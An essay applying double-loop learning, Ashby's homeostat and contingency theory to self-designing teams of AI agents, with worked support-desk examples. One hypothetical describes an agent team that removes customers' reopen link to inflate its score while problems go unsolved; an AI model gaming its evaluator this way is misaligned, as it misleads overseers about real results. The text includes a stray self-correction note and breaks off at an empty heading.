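# Double-loop learning and organizational self-design as models for restructuring AI collectives

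## Single-loop learning, double-loop learning and teams of AI agents

Single-loop learning and double-loop learning are two ways of correcting an error. In single-loop learning, a person or organization changes what it does but keeps the goal that made the result count as an error. In double-loop learning, it changes the goal itself, or the norm or value behind it. Chris Argyris, an organizational psychologist at Yale and later Harvard, and Donald Schön, a philosopher by training who taught at MIT, developed the distinction in the 1970s while studying how professionals and firms learn from their mistakes.

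The distinction also applies to groups of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Some of these groups can rewrite their division of labour, their instructions and, in some cases, the tests that score them. Such a group may raise its score repeatedly without ever revising what it is trying to achieve. Argyris and Schön's vocabulary is useful for describing that difference.

### Theories of action and governing variables

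Argyris and Schön started from a practical problem. In 1971 Charles E. Brown, who was training educational administrators to reform schools, asked the two of them how to make his trainees more effective. They came to suspect that people struggle to learn new ways of acting because the old ways already control what they do. In *Theory in Practice* (1974), which Gall (2001), in *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*, quotes at length, they called these ways of acting theories of action and gave them a standard form:

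*To bring about consequence C in situation S, do A, on assumptions a₁ to aₙ.*

Argyris and Schön (1996), in *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, add the values that make C desirable and apply the scheme to a sugar refiner. The firm's theory of action contains norms for performance, such as a target return on investment; strategies, such as where to build its plants; and assumptions that tie the strategies to the norms. One assumption might be that the firm must keep bringing in new technology to keep its return high.

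The 1974 book uses the term "governing variables" for the things that people use their theories of action to protect. Its examples are personal, such as anxiety, energy spent and time with other people, and it says we try to keep each of them within a range we can accept. Robinson's *Single and Double Loop Learning* gives a definition that applies better to organizations, in which governing variables specify what counts as effective action. On this reading, a governing variable is a goal, norm, value or assumption that determines what counts as an error or a success.

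Argyris and Schön's 1996 definition allows single-loop learning to change assumptions as well as strategies, as long as values stay the same. If the sugar refiner found that its return depended on careful maintenance and very little on new technology, it would drop an assumption and a strategy while aiming at the same return. An assumption governs only when it helps define success. Robinson's example includes an assumption of this kind. A supervisor has to tell an employee that his work is below standard, and wants both to persuade him and to spare his feelings. He praises most of the work and mentions the problem briefly, and nothing improves. He could look for a better way to persuade and protect at the same time. Or he could examine the standard by which he judges the conversation, by asking whether good criticism consists of balancing persuasion and protection.

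### The thermostat and the chemical firm

Argyris and Schön credited the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who used a thermostat as one of his examples. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) describes a thermostat set at 68 degrees. The thermostat corrects errors by turning the heat on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm, but it does not check whether 68 degrees is the right setting. Argyris wrote that double-loop learning would be "the equivalent of the thermostat questioning its order".

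The loops are feedback paths. In single-loop learning, a mismatch between expected and actual results leads to a change in strategy. For example, quality inspectors find a defective product and tell the engineers, who change the production method, or marketing managers see sales fall below target and look for a new campaign. In double-loop learning, the mismatch leads back to both the strategy and the values it serves. Argyris estimated that the vast majority of learning in organizations is single-loop, partly because single-loop learning keeps the work going and partly because most organizations suppress double-loop learning, often without realizing it.

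In Ashby's thermostat example, as Argyris and Schön retell it, the setting changes and the system then holds the room to the new temperature. A person could have changed the setting. In Argyris's version, the thermostat itself questions the setting. This difference matters a good deal for machines, because a system whose owner gives it a new target has a new governing variable but has not learned it through its own inquiry.

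Argyris used both terms in a 1976 paper, and in *Organizational Learning* (1978) he and Schön made them the centre of a theory of how organizations detect and correct error. The biographical article *Chris Argyris* quotes the book's definition of double-loop learning as correcting an error in ways that involve "the modification of an organization's underlying norms, policies and objectives".

Argyris's business example is a company with a troubled product, which he called Product X. Managers are engaged in single-loop learning when they ask how to make Product X better or more cheaply, and in double-loop learning when they ask whether the company should make it at all.

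The chemical firm in Argyris and Schön's 1996 chapter shows how people might get from one question to the other. The firm wants growth in sales and earnings and believes that its own inventions will supply it, so it sets up a research division. The division produces inventions, but some of them do not fit the business. To exploit them, the firm would have to switch from selling intermediate materials, which it understands, to selling unfamiliar consumer products that need new marketing and have much shorter product lives. That conflicts with another norm, which the managers may never have stated, that the running of the company should be predictable.

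This is a double-loop problem because the more efficient the research division becomes, the more unfamiliar products it hands to managers who want predictability, which worsens the conflict. The managers first have to notice that the norms of growth and predictability conflict, and then respond, but not every response counts as learning. If the chief executive sides with the researchers and overrules the old guard, or the factions reach a stalemate, the firm has settled the dispute without anyone understanding it better. If someone finds a kind of research that serves only the existing business and still delivers the growth, the firm has found a single-loop answer to what looked like a double-loop problem. It may instead reach double-loop learning by working out how much growth it would give up for how much predictability, or by asking why it adopted its growth target and which kinds of predictability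 matter to whom. It then sets new priorities or restates the norms, and goes on to use them.

Double-loop learning is not good in itself. Argyris and Schön say that the new values may be undesirable and that someone has to judge each case separately. Robinson adds that many errors need only a better strategy. The case for the second loop is narrower, which is that an organization that only improves its methods has no way of discovering that its aims are bad. Argyris and Schön's example is Eichmann's bureaucracy, which learned over time to send its victims to the gas chambers more efficiently.

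*Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "The case for the second loop" came out garbled. It should read: "The case for the second loop is narrower: an organization that only ever improves its methods has no way of discovering that its aims are bad."*

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

People can be wrong about their own theories of action. Argyris and Schön distinguished the espoused theory, which a person offers to explain or justify their behaviour, from the theory-in-use, which their behaviour actually follows. An observer has to infer a theory-in-use from conduct, much as a linguist infers a grammar from speech, and may come up with several candidates to test against further observation. In a company, the organization chart, policy statements and job descriptions often contain the espoused theory.

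Argyris (1982), in *The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning*, describes an exercise in which executives did not follow their own advice. He gave 15 top officers of a five-billion-dollar corporation some things that a manager, Y, had said to X, an older officer whose performance had slipped. The officers thought Y was blunt and one-sided, and sure to make X defensive. Argyris pointed out that telling Y so would also be blunt and one-sided, and they answered that they would never say it to his face. But they had also written out the conversation they would have with Y. In these scripts, five officers told Y their verdict directly and ten led him towards it with questions. Both groups kept control of the conversation and judged Y without testing their view of him, which is what they had advised Y not to do to X.

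Argyris reports the same result from 27 groups, totaling slightly under 1,000 people. The evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, since it rests on written scripts and on his guesses at what Y would have thought. *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and his associates also did most of the research on these models.

Argyris and Schön say that an organization learns only if its theory-in-use changes. A social service agency has not learned, for example, if it keeps sorting its clients into "single parents" and "abused children" after its social workers have learned that these categories miss what matters about the people they serve. A change in theory-in-use can also be what Argyris and Schön call deterioration, as when staff grow sloppy because demand has fallen. To count a change as learning, they look for an inquiry on the organization's behalf that changes what it does and leaves a lasting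 trace of the lesson in its members' minds or in its files and procedures.

### Agents, collectives and benchmarks

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop. The model receives a task and a list of tools, and produces text that may include a request to use one of them, such as opening a file or running code. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

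An AI collective is a group of such agents that divide a task and exchange messages or work. In a coding team, one agent might write the program, another test it and a third review it, while a manager agent splits up the job and assembles the results. All four may run on the same model. Each agent's role comes mostly from the instructions and tools it receives. The links between agents determine which agents receive another's output, and a shared memory, often a folder of files, holds the information they all need.

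Most AI collectives are organizations by Argyris and Schön's criteria. Their example is a crowd of students protesting against their university's financial aid policy. The crowd becomes an organization as it acquires procedures for deciding in the group's name, gives individuals authority to act for it, and draws a boundary around its membership. An AI collective usually has all of these from the start, because its builders write into the code which agents belong, which one may submit the final answer, and how the group settles on it.

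An AI collective is less comparable to a firm in how it remembers. A firm keeps much of its knowledge in people's heads, while an agent usually begins a new task with only its trained model and the text the surrounding program supplies. A lesson from the last task is lost unless something has written it into a file, an instruction or the code, or trained the model on it. This makes the collective's lasting changes easier to inspect than a firm's, but it does not make its theory-in-use easy to identify. An instruction to put correctness before speed, for example, is an espoused theory, and only the record of what the agents did will show whether they followed it.

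Builders commonly use a benchmark to measure how well a collective works. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. For example, a coding benchmark might consist of several hundred bugs in real software, each with tests that a correct fix should pass, and the score is the share of bugs fixed. The part that does the scoring is called the evaluator, and it can be a set of tests, a written rubric or another model acting as judge.

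A self-designing agent system is a collective, or a program that builds one, that changes its own roles, links, instructions or code. Theorists proposed organizational self-design for human firms long before language models existed. In the software version, an improvement procedure, often a separate agent, examines records of earlier work and proposes a change, such as a new reviewer or a different working rule. The collective tries some tasks with the change, and the evaluator scores the results. In the simplest design, the system keeps the change if the score goes up. The underlying model does not have to change.

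In Argyris and Schön's scheme, the benchmark task is the situation, a high score is the intended consequence, and the arrangement of agents is the action. The evaluator corresponds to the thermostat's setting of 68 degrees. A simple system of this kind can replace all its roles and rules and still be doing single-loop learning.

### A new route or a new destination

Suppose that four agents maintain a clinic's booking software and pass 140 of the 200 tests that score their work. The improvement procedure changes the team's means by adding a second reviewer and letting the tester report straight to the programmer, and the team now passes 170.

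Then one agent reads the clinic's complaints and finds that patients are arriving for double-booked appointments, which none of the tests check for. If the team writes in its notes that the tests measure the wrong thing but keeps trying to pass the same 200, only its espoused theory has changed. If it starts working to prevent double bookings, and accepts a lower score on the old tests where they conflict with that aim, it has changed the goal it works toward.

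Even that case is debatable, because the team may have aimed to make useful booking software all along and merely found a better measure of it. A team could also rewrite the tests for a worse reason, to make its existing code pass more of them, and its aim would still be a high score. Knowing which part of a self-designing system changed is not enough to tell whether the system revised its goal or found a better way to raise a score that someone else defined.

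## How to tell a revised goal from a revised means

Whether the clinic's agents revised their goal depends on which goal one means. Preventing double bookings is a new aim for a team that used to aim at passing 200 tests, but it is also a means to useful booking software, which is in turn a means to treating patients on time. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how organizations make decisions, described such chains in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, quotes the central idea that each level of the chain is an end for the levels below it and a means for the levels above.

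A governing variable therefore governs at a particular level. Suppose a software company runs its support desk with a team of AI agents. The company wants to keep its subscribers by solving their problems. It believes quick service helps, so it tells the team to close each ticket (a customer's request) within ten minutes. The team meets that target by sending out standard help pages. The ten-minute limit defines success for the team, but for the company it is a way of keeping subscribers, and it may be a poor one.

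In its first week the team receives 1,000 tickets and closes 820 of them within ten minutes. Customers reopen 80 of the 1,000 by writing again about the same problem within seven days. The team's improvement procedure then adds a working rule that agents should close a ticket as soon as they have sent a relevant help page. By the eighth week the team closes 950 of 1,000 tickets within ten minutes, and customers reopen 220. The score has risen from 82% to 95%, while the number of tickets that stay closed has fallen from 920 to 780.

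People can evaluate an activity only against the goals above it, according to TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a summary of Simon's theory. They can learn from experience whether a means works, but they can validate a choice of ends only by fiat or consensus. The company could learn from its records that the ten-minute limit drives subscribers away, but not that it ought to want subscribers.

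Simon himself thought the chain too simple. In the passage that Simonsen quotes, he objects that it hides the comparison between alternatives, does not completely separate facts from values, and neglects time. The ten-minute limit, for example, mixes a value with a factual claim, because it combines a preference for speed with a guess that speed keeps customers. Simon also observed that organizations keep adapting their objectives to what their customers value, because they cannot survive without customers. A firm that changes its products for that reason has a new objective but still aims to stay in business.

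### Ashby's two feedbacks

Argyris and Schön took the idea of a second loop from Ashby, whose machine could change much about itself while keeping the same goal. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby wanted to explain how an animal's behaviour comes to suit its surroundings. His usual example was a kitten that at first behaves chaotically near a fire and later behaves sensibly.

*Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* (Geoghegan and Pangaro, 2004) applies Ashby's theory to companies and explains its two loops using a kitten near a fire. In the first loop, the kitten senses the fire and adjusts its distance from it. The second, slower loop carries information about what Ashby called essential variables, such as body temperature, which the kitten must keep within limits to survive. When one of these variables leaves its limits, the second loop changes how the kitten reacts to the fire.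 The two loops suit two kinds of disturbance that Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes in a lecture on Ashby: frequent small shocks, and occasional lasting changes in conditions that can make an old way of reacting useless.

Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four units, to test the idea. Each unit has a pivoted magnet on top and sends the other three units a current that grows as its magnet swings away from the centre. These currents push the other units' magnets, and the settings at each input control the direction and strength of the push. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a disturbance, and with others they drive each other further and further out.

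The second feedback replaces bad settings. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a switch steps to its next position, which brings in new settings that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches have 25 positions each, so the machine can try 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The switches keep stepping until the magnets come back. In one run with a single unit, Ashby's operator reversed a connection, and the first new setting restored stability. When the operator reversed it again, the machine went through three useless settings before the fourth held.

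*Design for a Brain* compares the homeostat with an aeroplane's autopilot. An autopilot connected backwards to the wing controls will increase every roll it should correct until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first. Once the roll became large enough, the homeostat's switches would step through new settings until one brought the plane level.

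The homeostat has changed its whole rule of behaviour but not its goal. Ashby fixed the limit at 45 degrees, and no switch in the machine can change it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies Ashby's theory to AI agents, writes the requirement as *x(t) ∈ Ω* at all times *t*, where *x(t)* is the state of the system and *Ω* is the region in which it remains viable. In that notation, a revised means is a new way of staying inside *Ω*, and a revised goal is a new *Ω*. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) likewise says that Ashby's systems reorganize to preserve their internal norms.

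The homeostat's second feedback is single-loop learning by Argyris and Schön's definition, because it changes a strategy but not the value behind it. Their thermostat analogy, by contrast, describes a change in the setting itself. Nguy (2026) points out in *Allostatic Control Systems* that Ashby's 1960 edition briefly mentions a provisional change of sub-goal but leaves it out of the formal theory. A sub-goal is an intermediate goal in Simon's chain. A kitten that learns to sit further from the fire has revised the distance it tries to keep, but it still needs the same body temperature.

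### Rules for changing rules

Richard Cyert and James March described a similar arrangement in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a firm responds to short-run feedback by following fairly definite rules, and over a longer period it changes those rules according to more general ones. The support team works this way. Its definite rule is to close a ticket after sending a help page, and the general rule behind it is to keep any change that raises the share of tickets closed within ten minutes.

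Cyert and March also let the target move. Simon had argued that administrators usually look for a course of action that is good enough, and Cyert and March asked what sets that level, which they called the aspiration level. In their account it depends on the firm's previous aspiration, its own recent results and the results of comparable firms:

*Aₜ = a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Eₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁*

Here *A* is the aspiration, *E* the firm's own result, *C* the result of comparable firms, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the support desk uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for *A*, *E* and *C*. Its current limit is ten minutes, its agents average eight, and other companies average nine. The new limit is 5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 9.2 minutes. If the agents had averaged 14 minutes, the limit would have risen to 11.

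Suppose a fixed formula resets the target for how quickly tickets are closed, using evidence about how fast people close them. The number that defines success changes without anyone asking whether speed is worth aiming at. If every new target counted as a revised goal, each run of the formula would count as double-loop learning.

Learning can also improve without a change of goal. In 1942 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson introduced the term deutero-learning for learning to learn. He drew on experiments in which people memorized lists of nonsense syllables. With practice they got better at each list, and they also learned new lists faster than earlier ones. People can improve in both ways without asking whether the lists are worth memorizing.

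Argyris and Schön borrowed the term for organizations. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* they say that an organization's capacity to learn depends on its channels of communication, information systems, routines and incentives, and on whether its members treat each other openly or defensively. Organizational deutero-learning happens when members discover and change these conditions. They call it a kind of double-loop learning, but that seems right only when the change extends to the values that govern inquiry. One of their examples is a firm that required 275 signatures to approve an innovation. Cutting the number of signatures corrects an inefficiency, while asking why nobody had questioned the requirement might change what people there feel free to question.

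Later management writers added a "triple loop" above single- and double-loop learning. Paul Tosey, Max Visser and Mark Saunders reviewed this literature in 2012 and found that the term does not appear in Argyris and Schön's published work. They also found that writers use it for three different things: a level beyond double-loop learning, deutero-learning, and the third level of learning in Bateson's scheme. They warned against assuming that a higher level is a better one. Because writers use the term inconsistently, naming the part of a system that changed is more useful than counting loops.

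### Six things a collective can change

The changes open to an AI collective fall under six headings, shown here with an example of each from the support team.

| What changes | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What agents do on a particular task | An agent asks for the invoice number before answering a billing question |
| Structure | The roles of the agents and the links between them | The team adds a billing agent and sends it every billing ticket |
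| Working rules | Written instructions that apply across tasks | Agents must check that a refund has gone through before they close the ticket |
| Improvement procedure | The process that proposes changes | The improvement agent studies reopened tickets instead of slow ones |
| Evaluator | The test or judge that scores the work | A ticket succeeds only if it closes within ten minutes and stays closed for seven days |
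| Purpose | What the collective tries to bring about | The team tries to solve the customer's problem, however long that takes |

Asking for an invoice number affects one ticket, while adding a billing agent affects hundreds. Both may help the team meet its ten-minute limit, and the team can do either without questioning that limit. The refund rule is harder to classify. It may slow the team down, so a team that adopts it may already care about something besides speed.

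A better improvement procedure can identify the right problem and still fail to fix it. Suppose the improvement agent reads the reopened tickets, concludes that the help-page rule is the cause, and tries a week without it. Customers reopen 90 tickets instead of 220, but the share closed within ten minutes falls from 95% to 85%. If the procedure keeps only changes that raise that share, the agent will restore the rule.

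A new evaluator can change whether past results count as an improvement. In the first week, 60 of the 80 reopened tickets had closed within ten minutes, so 760 of the original 820 successes also meet the seven-day condition. In the eighth week, 210 of the 220 reopened tickets had closed within ten minutes, so 740 of the original 950 successes meet it. Under the new evaluator, the team's success rate falls from 76% to 74% instead of rising from 82% to 95%.

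Purpose is the hardest of the six to locate, because an observer has to infer it from what the collective does, as with any theory-in-use. Suppose a fault on the company's billing page causes 300 tickets a week, and the team closes 295 of them within ten minutes. A team that wants to solve customers' problems will report the fault. Once the company repairs it, the team receives 700 tickets a week and closes 655 of them within ten minutes. Its score on the old evaluator drops from 95% to about 94%, although 300 fewer customers a week need help.

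An edit further down the table may not be deeper. A programmer may change the evaluator only to correct a faulty clock, and a single working rule, such as never closing a ticket against the customer's wishes, can introduce a new value. In Argyris and Schön's chapter, a bank introduces just-in-time paper processing in one division and may end up changing the norms by which it evaluates and rewards all its divisions. They advise looking at where an inquiry leads as well as where it begins.

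### Four questions about a change

The same edit can be a revised goal in one system and a trick for raising the score in another. Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Could the system write to the item that changed?
2. Did evidence against the item itself prompt the change?
3. By what standard did the system, or its owner, accept the change?
4. Did later behaviour follow the change?

Write access comes in degrees. A team might be free to edit its evaluator, able to propose edits that a manager has to approve, or unable to change it at all. The homeostat could change its settings but not its 45-degree limit. If the support desk's managers rewrite the evaluator on their own initiative, the agents have not revised their goal, but the company may have learned something, since the managers belong to it. Judging whether a system has write access therefore requires specifying who belongs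 to the system.

A bad outcome does not by itself show that the goal was wrong. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) discuss a customer-service rule that tells an AI system to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. One customer only wants to know the amount of a refund, and repeated empathy makes matters worse. An organization could conclude that empathy was the wrong action and forbid it. Li and Zhao would instead conclude that the system misjudged what the customer needed, and have it check for this next time. Their diagnosis is more useful and improves how the system chooses its means, but like the ban, it leaves the goal of satisfying the customer unchanged.

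Nguy proposes five conditions for evidence that could justify changing a goal. The evidence should reflect the needs the system exists to serve, record a real loss, and bear on whether the goal was wrong rather than only on whether the outcome was bad. It should also help distinguish a wrong goal from faulty sensing or poor execution, and allow for the system's own influence on what it observes. In practice, this means asking whether a different permissible goal would have served better.

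The company could test the ten-minute limit by lifting it for 200 tickets chosen at random. At the usual rate of 22%, customers would reopen 44 of them. If they reopen only ten, the limit is probably doing harm. If they still reopen about 44, the fault probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the help-page rule, which the agents could still be following without the time limit.

The company also has to record reopened tickets, because a team that measures only time to closure will find only errors in timing. Geoghegan and Pangaro argue that a company cannot detect an error it cannot express in its current language. Li and Zhao make a related point about AI systems, which is that someone has to add a new variable when the existing ones cannot explain a failure.

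A moving goal is weak evidence of learning, as an experiment by Nguy illustrates. Nguy simulated a program that flags items whose scores pass a threshold and can move the threshold as it learns which flags were right. In one condition, the scores contained no information about which items deserved a flag, yet every version of the program that could move its threshold still did.

In the main part of the experiment, the program did worse when it was too careful about waiting for results. The share of items that deserved a flag changed three times over 4,000 decisions, so the best threshold changed too. One version of the program grouped its decisions into batches of 50 and used a batch to adjust its threshold only after at least 70% of that batch's results had arrived. An otherwise identical version used the most recent results it had. Waiting increased losses from errors by 1.51% on average,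 and the version that waited did worse in 71 of 100 paired runs. After the first change in the share of items that deserved a flag, it failed to get close to the best threshold in 94 runs, compared with 81 for the other version.

Nguy's rule of thumb is that evidence should take at least as long to mature (*Tₘ*) as the system takes to settle after a change (*Tᵣ*), but less time than the conditions last (*Tₑ*), or *Tᵣ ≤ Tₘ < Tₑ*. Reopened tickets take seven days to count, so if the company changes its product every five days, the team will be revising its goals based on a version that has already been replaced. The simulation is small and tests only one way of waiting, but it is a good reason not to let the question about evidence require certainty before any goal may change.

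The standard of acceptance is often the most revealing of the four. If the team keeps a change because it raises the existing score, the changed item was a means to that score, even if the team's files label it "goals". If the team accepts a new evaluator because the team's work scores well on it, the test is circular, and an evaluator that passed everything would do best. If the company instead adopts the seven-day condition because subscribers whose tickets stay closed are more likely to renew, it has judged the team's goal by the goal above it in Simon's chain.

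Behaviour is easiest to check on tasks where the old and new goals call for different actions. For example, there might be 100 tickets that the agents could close quickly with a help page without solving the problem. Under the old limit, the agents kept 12 of these open and continued working on them. If they now keep 85 open, their goal has changed. If they keep 14 open, the statement of purpose in their files has changed, but they still act on the old theory-in-use.

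The seven-day condition shows why the questions have to be asked together. Suppose the team itself adds the condition after the trial with 200 tickets, the company approves it because it helps to keep subscribers, and the agents start leaving difficult tickets open. That is a revised goal at the level of the team. Now suppose a team at another company makes the same edit, then removes the link that customers use to reopen a ticket. Reopened tickets fall from 220 to 15 and the score rises, while the customers' problems remain unsolved. This team has write access and can point to real evidence of harm, but its later behaviour shows that it is still pursuing a high score.

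### Is every double loop a single loop from above?

A sceptic could accept all of these answers and still deny that anyone has revised a goal. The first support team changed its target because the old one was losing subscribers, so it corrected a strategy while the company's goal stayed the same. Any standard used to accept a change works like the thermostat's setting, so every double loop would be a single loop seen from one level higher.

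Ashby's work gives this objection some support. In his introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), Jeffrey Goldstein writes that Ashby rejected the idea that a machine or organism could change its organization by itself. In the homeostat, a higher level resets the lower one at random. Nguy's program also fits the objection. It adjusts its threshold, but it cannot change the penalties, which stay at 1 for a wrong flag and 2 for a missed item throughout.

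*Design for a Brain* also contains a good reply. Ashby asks how his machine, the homeostat, differs from an ordinary stable one such as the autopilot. If one includes every variable, even the switches, he finds no essential difference, because each machine has a single permanent pattern of behaviour. If one watches only the variables the machines are supposed to control, the difference is obvious, because the autopilot has one way of reacting while the homeostat tries several until one works. Both descriptions are correct, but the second shows why only the homeostat would save a plane with its controls connected in reverse.

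Suppose two companies both want to keep their subscribers, and each has a support team with a ten-minute limit, but only one team can revise its limit. At the company level, both teams are pursuing a fixed goal by various means. When the limit starts to do harm, however, one team can drop it, while the other can only get better at meeting it. The distinction between revising a goal and revising a means therefore still predicts which errors each team can correct when it is applied to the team's own target, even if both teams fit the same description at the company level.

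The reply works only if one specifies the level, preferably before looking at the results. Otherwise a developer could pick any intermediate setting that a system adjusts, call it a goal and claim double-loop learning. Argyris and Schön's chapter describes several levels inside an organization, from individuals through groups and departments to the whole, each with its own values and each treating the rest as its environment. It is much easier to test the claim that "the team revised its response-time target, and the company's aim of keeping subscribers stayed fixed" than the claim that "the system learned to question its goals."

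It is less clear what happens at the top of the chain. The managers of Argyris and Schön's chemical firm might have no higher goal to help them choose between growth and predictability, and would have to reach an agreement without one. Unlike a thermostat's setting, their procedure for agreeing does not determine in advance which norm they will end up with, though a sceptic can still call it a fixed standard. AI agents that decide reopened tickets matter more than speed probably draw on their instructions and on what developers trained their model to value. They can revise the target of their task without examining those higher standards, just as human support staff usually leave their employer's standards unexamined.

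## Matching structure to the task: contingency theory and its tests on agent teams

A specialist billing agent is useful to the support desk only if enough customers have billing problems to keep it busy. Contingency theory holds more generally that no structure is best everywhere, and that an organization does well when its structure fits its circumstances, including its size, the uncertainty of its work and how far one part of the work depends on another. Organization theorists developed this view by studying firms, and researchers have begun to test it on teams of language models.

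### Work that divides cleanly

Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, explained why dividing work can be worthwhile. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within each part. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes the two consequences he drew, that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. For example, warehouse staff can pack today's orders without knowing what each salesperson is doing, but their workload over a year depends on total sales.

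Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one piece, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. *The Architecture of Complexity* counts 111 small assemblies per watch, and an interruption undoes at most one of them. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch, and Hora needs about 1,170. Simon calculated that Hora would be 4,000 times as productive, which is too high by a factor of about two. Study questions from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing the error.

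Hora's method works because his units hold together on their own. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, thought it a little optimistic to expect this of complex systems in general, because links between the parts can have large and unpredictable effects. For example, if two coding agents each write half of a program, one can break the other's half by changing the format of a file that both halves read.

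### How links grow

A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links if every member can talk to every other, and *n* − 1 if one member coordinates and the others talk only to that coordinator. A third arrangement divides the team into modules of four. The members of each module all talk to one another, and one lead from each module talks to the other leads.

| Team size | Everyone linked | One coordinator | Modules of four |
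|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 13 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 30 |
| 32 | 496 | 31 | 76 |

Reducing the number of links between agents can lengthen the routes their messages take. Suppose 16 agents in four modules need to make 100 exchanges. An exchange inside a module takes one message, but an exchange between ordinary members of different modules takes three, because it passes through both modules' leads. If 90 of the exchanges stay inside modules, the team sends 90 + 30 = 120 messages. If only 40 do, it sends 40 + 180 = 220. Modules therefore save effort only when their boundaries follow the dependencies in the work, which is Simon's condition. A single coordinator would have to relay every exchange between workers, and the whole team might have to wait for it.

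Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, use the same formula and stress that it counts possible links, not messages sent. They also varied the size of a software team from 1 agent to 32 on eight web development tasks and counted the tokens (word fragments) that the models read and wrote. Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at around eight agents on most tasks, and then rose. This does not show that eight is the best size, because total tokens kept growing with the team and the comparison did not measure software quality.

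### Stable and changing conditions

In *The Management of Innovation* (1961), Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker compared about twenty British firms, several of them Scottish companies trying to enter electronics, and described two forms of management. In a mechanistic firm, people have fixed duties, instructions travel down the hierarchy and information travels up. In an organic firm, people redefine their tasks as they work and consult whoever knows the answer. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions and the organic form suited changing ones, because unfamiliar problems rarely fall within anyone's fixed duties.

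In *Organization and Environment* (1967), Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch asked what holds a firm together when its departments need to be different. They studied ten American firms that made plastics, packaged foods or containers. They used "differentiation" to mean how far departments differ in their goals, time horizons and ways of working, and "integration" to mean how well the departments collaborate. A research laboratory that plans years ahead and a sales office that plans weeks ahead may find it hard to agree because each is doing its job well. The plastics firms faced the most uncertainty, and the most successful of them had very different departments and also integrated them well, with the help of people whose job was to coordinate. In the more stable container business, the successful firm needed less differentiation and could leave integration to its ordinary chain of command. The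 sample was small, but later writers adopted both the concepts and the name "contingency theory" from this study.

Jay Galbraith put these findings in terms of information in the early 1970s. He defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. The larger the difference, the more people have to find out and decide during the work. Rules cover the cases that someone foresaw, and people refer exceptions to their managers. When there are too many exceptions for the managers to handle, the organization can reduce its need for information by setting up self-contained teams or by allowing slack, such as longer deadlines. Or it can process more information by investing in better reporting systems or by letting departments deal with each other directly.

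Galbraith added that an organization that does none of this will get slack anyway, as worse performance. For example, a support desk with too many unfamiliar tickets will start taking 14 minutes on each one, regardless of its stated limit.

### The cycle of misfit, and who sets the standard

Lex Donaldson, a longtime defender of the theory, extended it to explain how organizations change, a process he called structural adaptation to regain fit. When an organization's circumstances change, its structure no longer fits them and performance falls. Once performance drops below the level managers find acceptable, they change the structure, which restores fit, and performance recovers. In a typical case, a company with one department each for production, sales and research branches out into unrelated products. Its central managers can no longer keep track of everything, profits fall, and the company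 reorganizes into a division for each product.

The support team could go through the same cycle. Suppose the company launches a second product, and many tickets now involve both billing and a technical fault. The two specialist agents pass these tickets back and forth, and the share closed within ten minutes drops from 95% to 80%. The team replaces the specialists with two agents, one for each product, that handle whole tickets, and the share rises to 94%.

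The cycle is single-loop learning, even though the team has reorganized completely. The ten-minute share was used to detect the misfit, trigger the change and confirm that it had worked, and no step in the cycle could have led to questioning that measure. The acceptable level of performance plays the same role in Donaldson's cycle as the 45-degree limit does in Ashby's homeostat.

The British organization theorist John Child objected in 1972 that theories of this kind left out choice. He argued that an organization's leading group has some say over which markets to enter, which structure to adopt and what level of performance to accept. A company with comfortable profits can keep a badly fitting structure for years because its managers like it. *Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) treats the disagreement as one between a deterministic "system-structural"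 view and a voluntaristic "strategic choice" view. *John Child*, a page of quotations about his work, mentions critics who went further than he did and considered contingency theory a convenient ideology for managers, because it presents arrangements that harm employees as inevitable. The page places Child between these critics and the theory, since he accepts that circumstances matter but finds room for choice at several stages.

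Donaldson can answer part of this objection. Managers may tolerate a misfit for a while, but competition will eventually make it too expensive. The harder problem for him is that his cycle depends on a standard of acceptable performance but does not explain where that standard comes from.

However, choosing a standard is not in itself double-loop learning. Managers who accept lower profits to protect their own departments have changed what counts as success without any evidence that the old target was wrong. Child's argument is most useful for showing that a revision of goals could come from whoever has the power to decide what level of performance is good enough.

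### Formal descriptions of an agent organization

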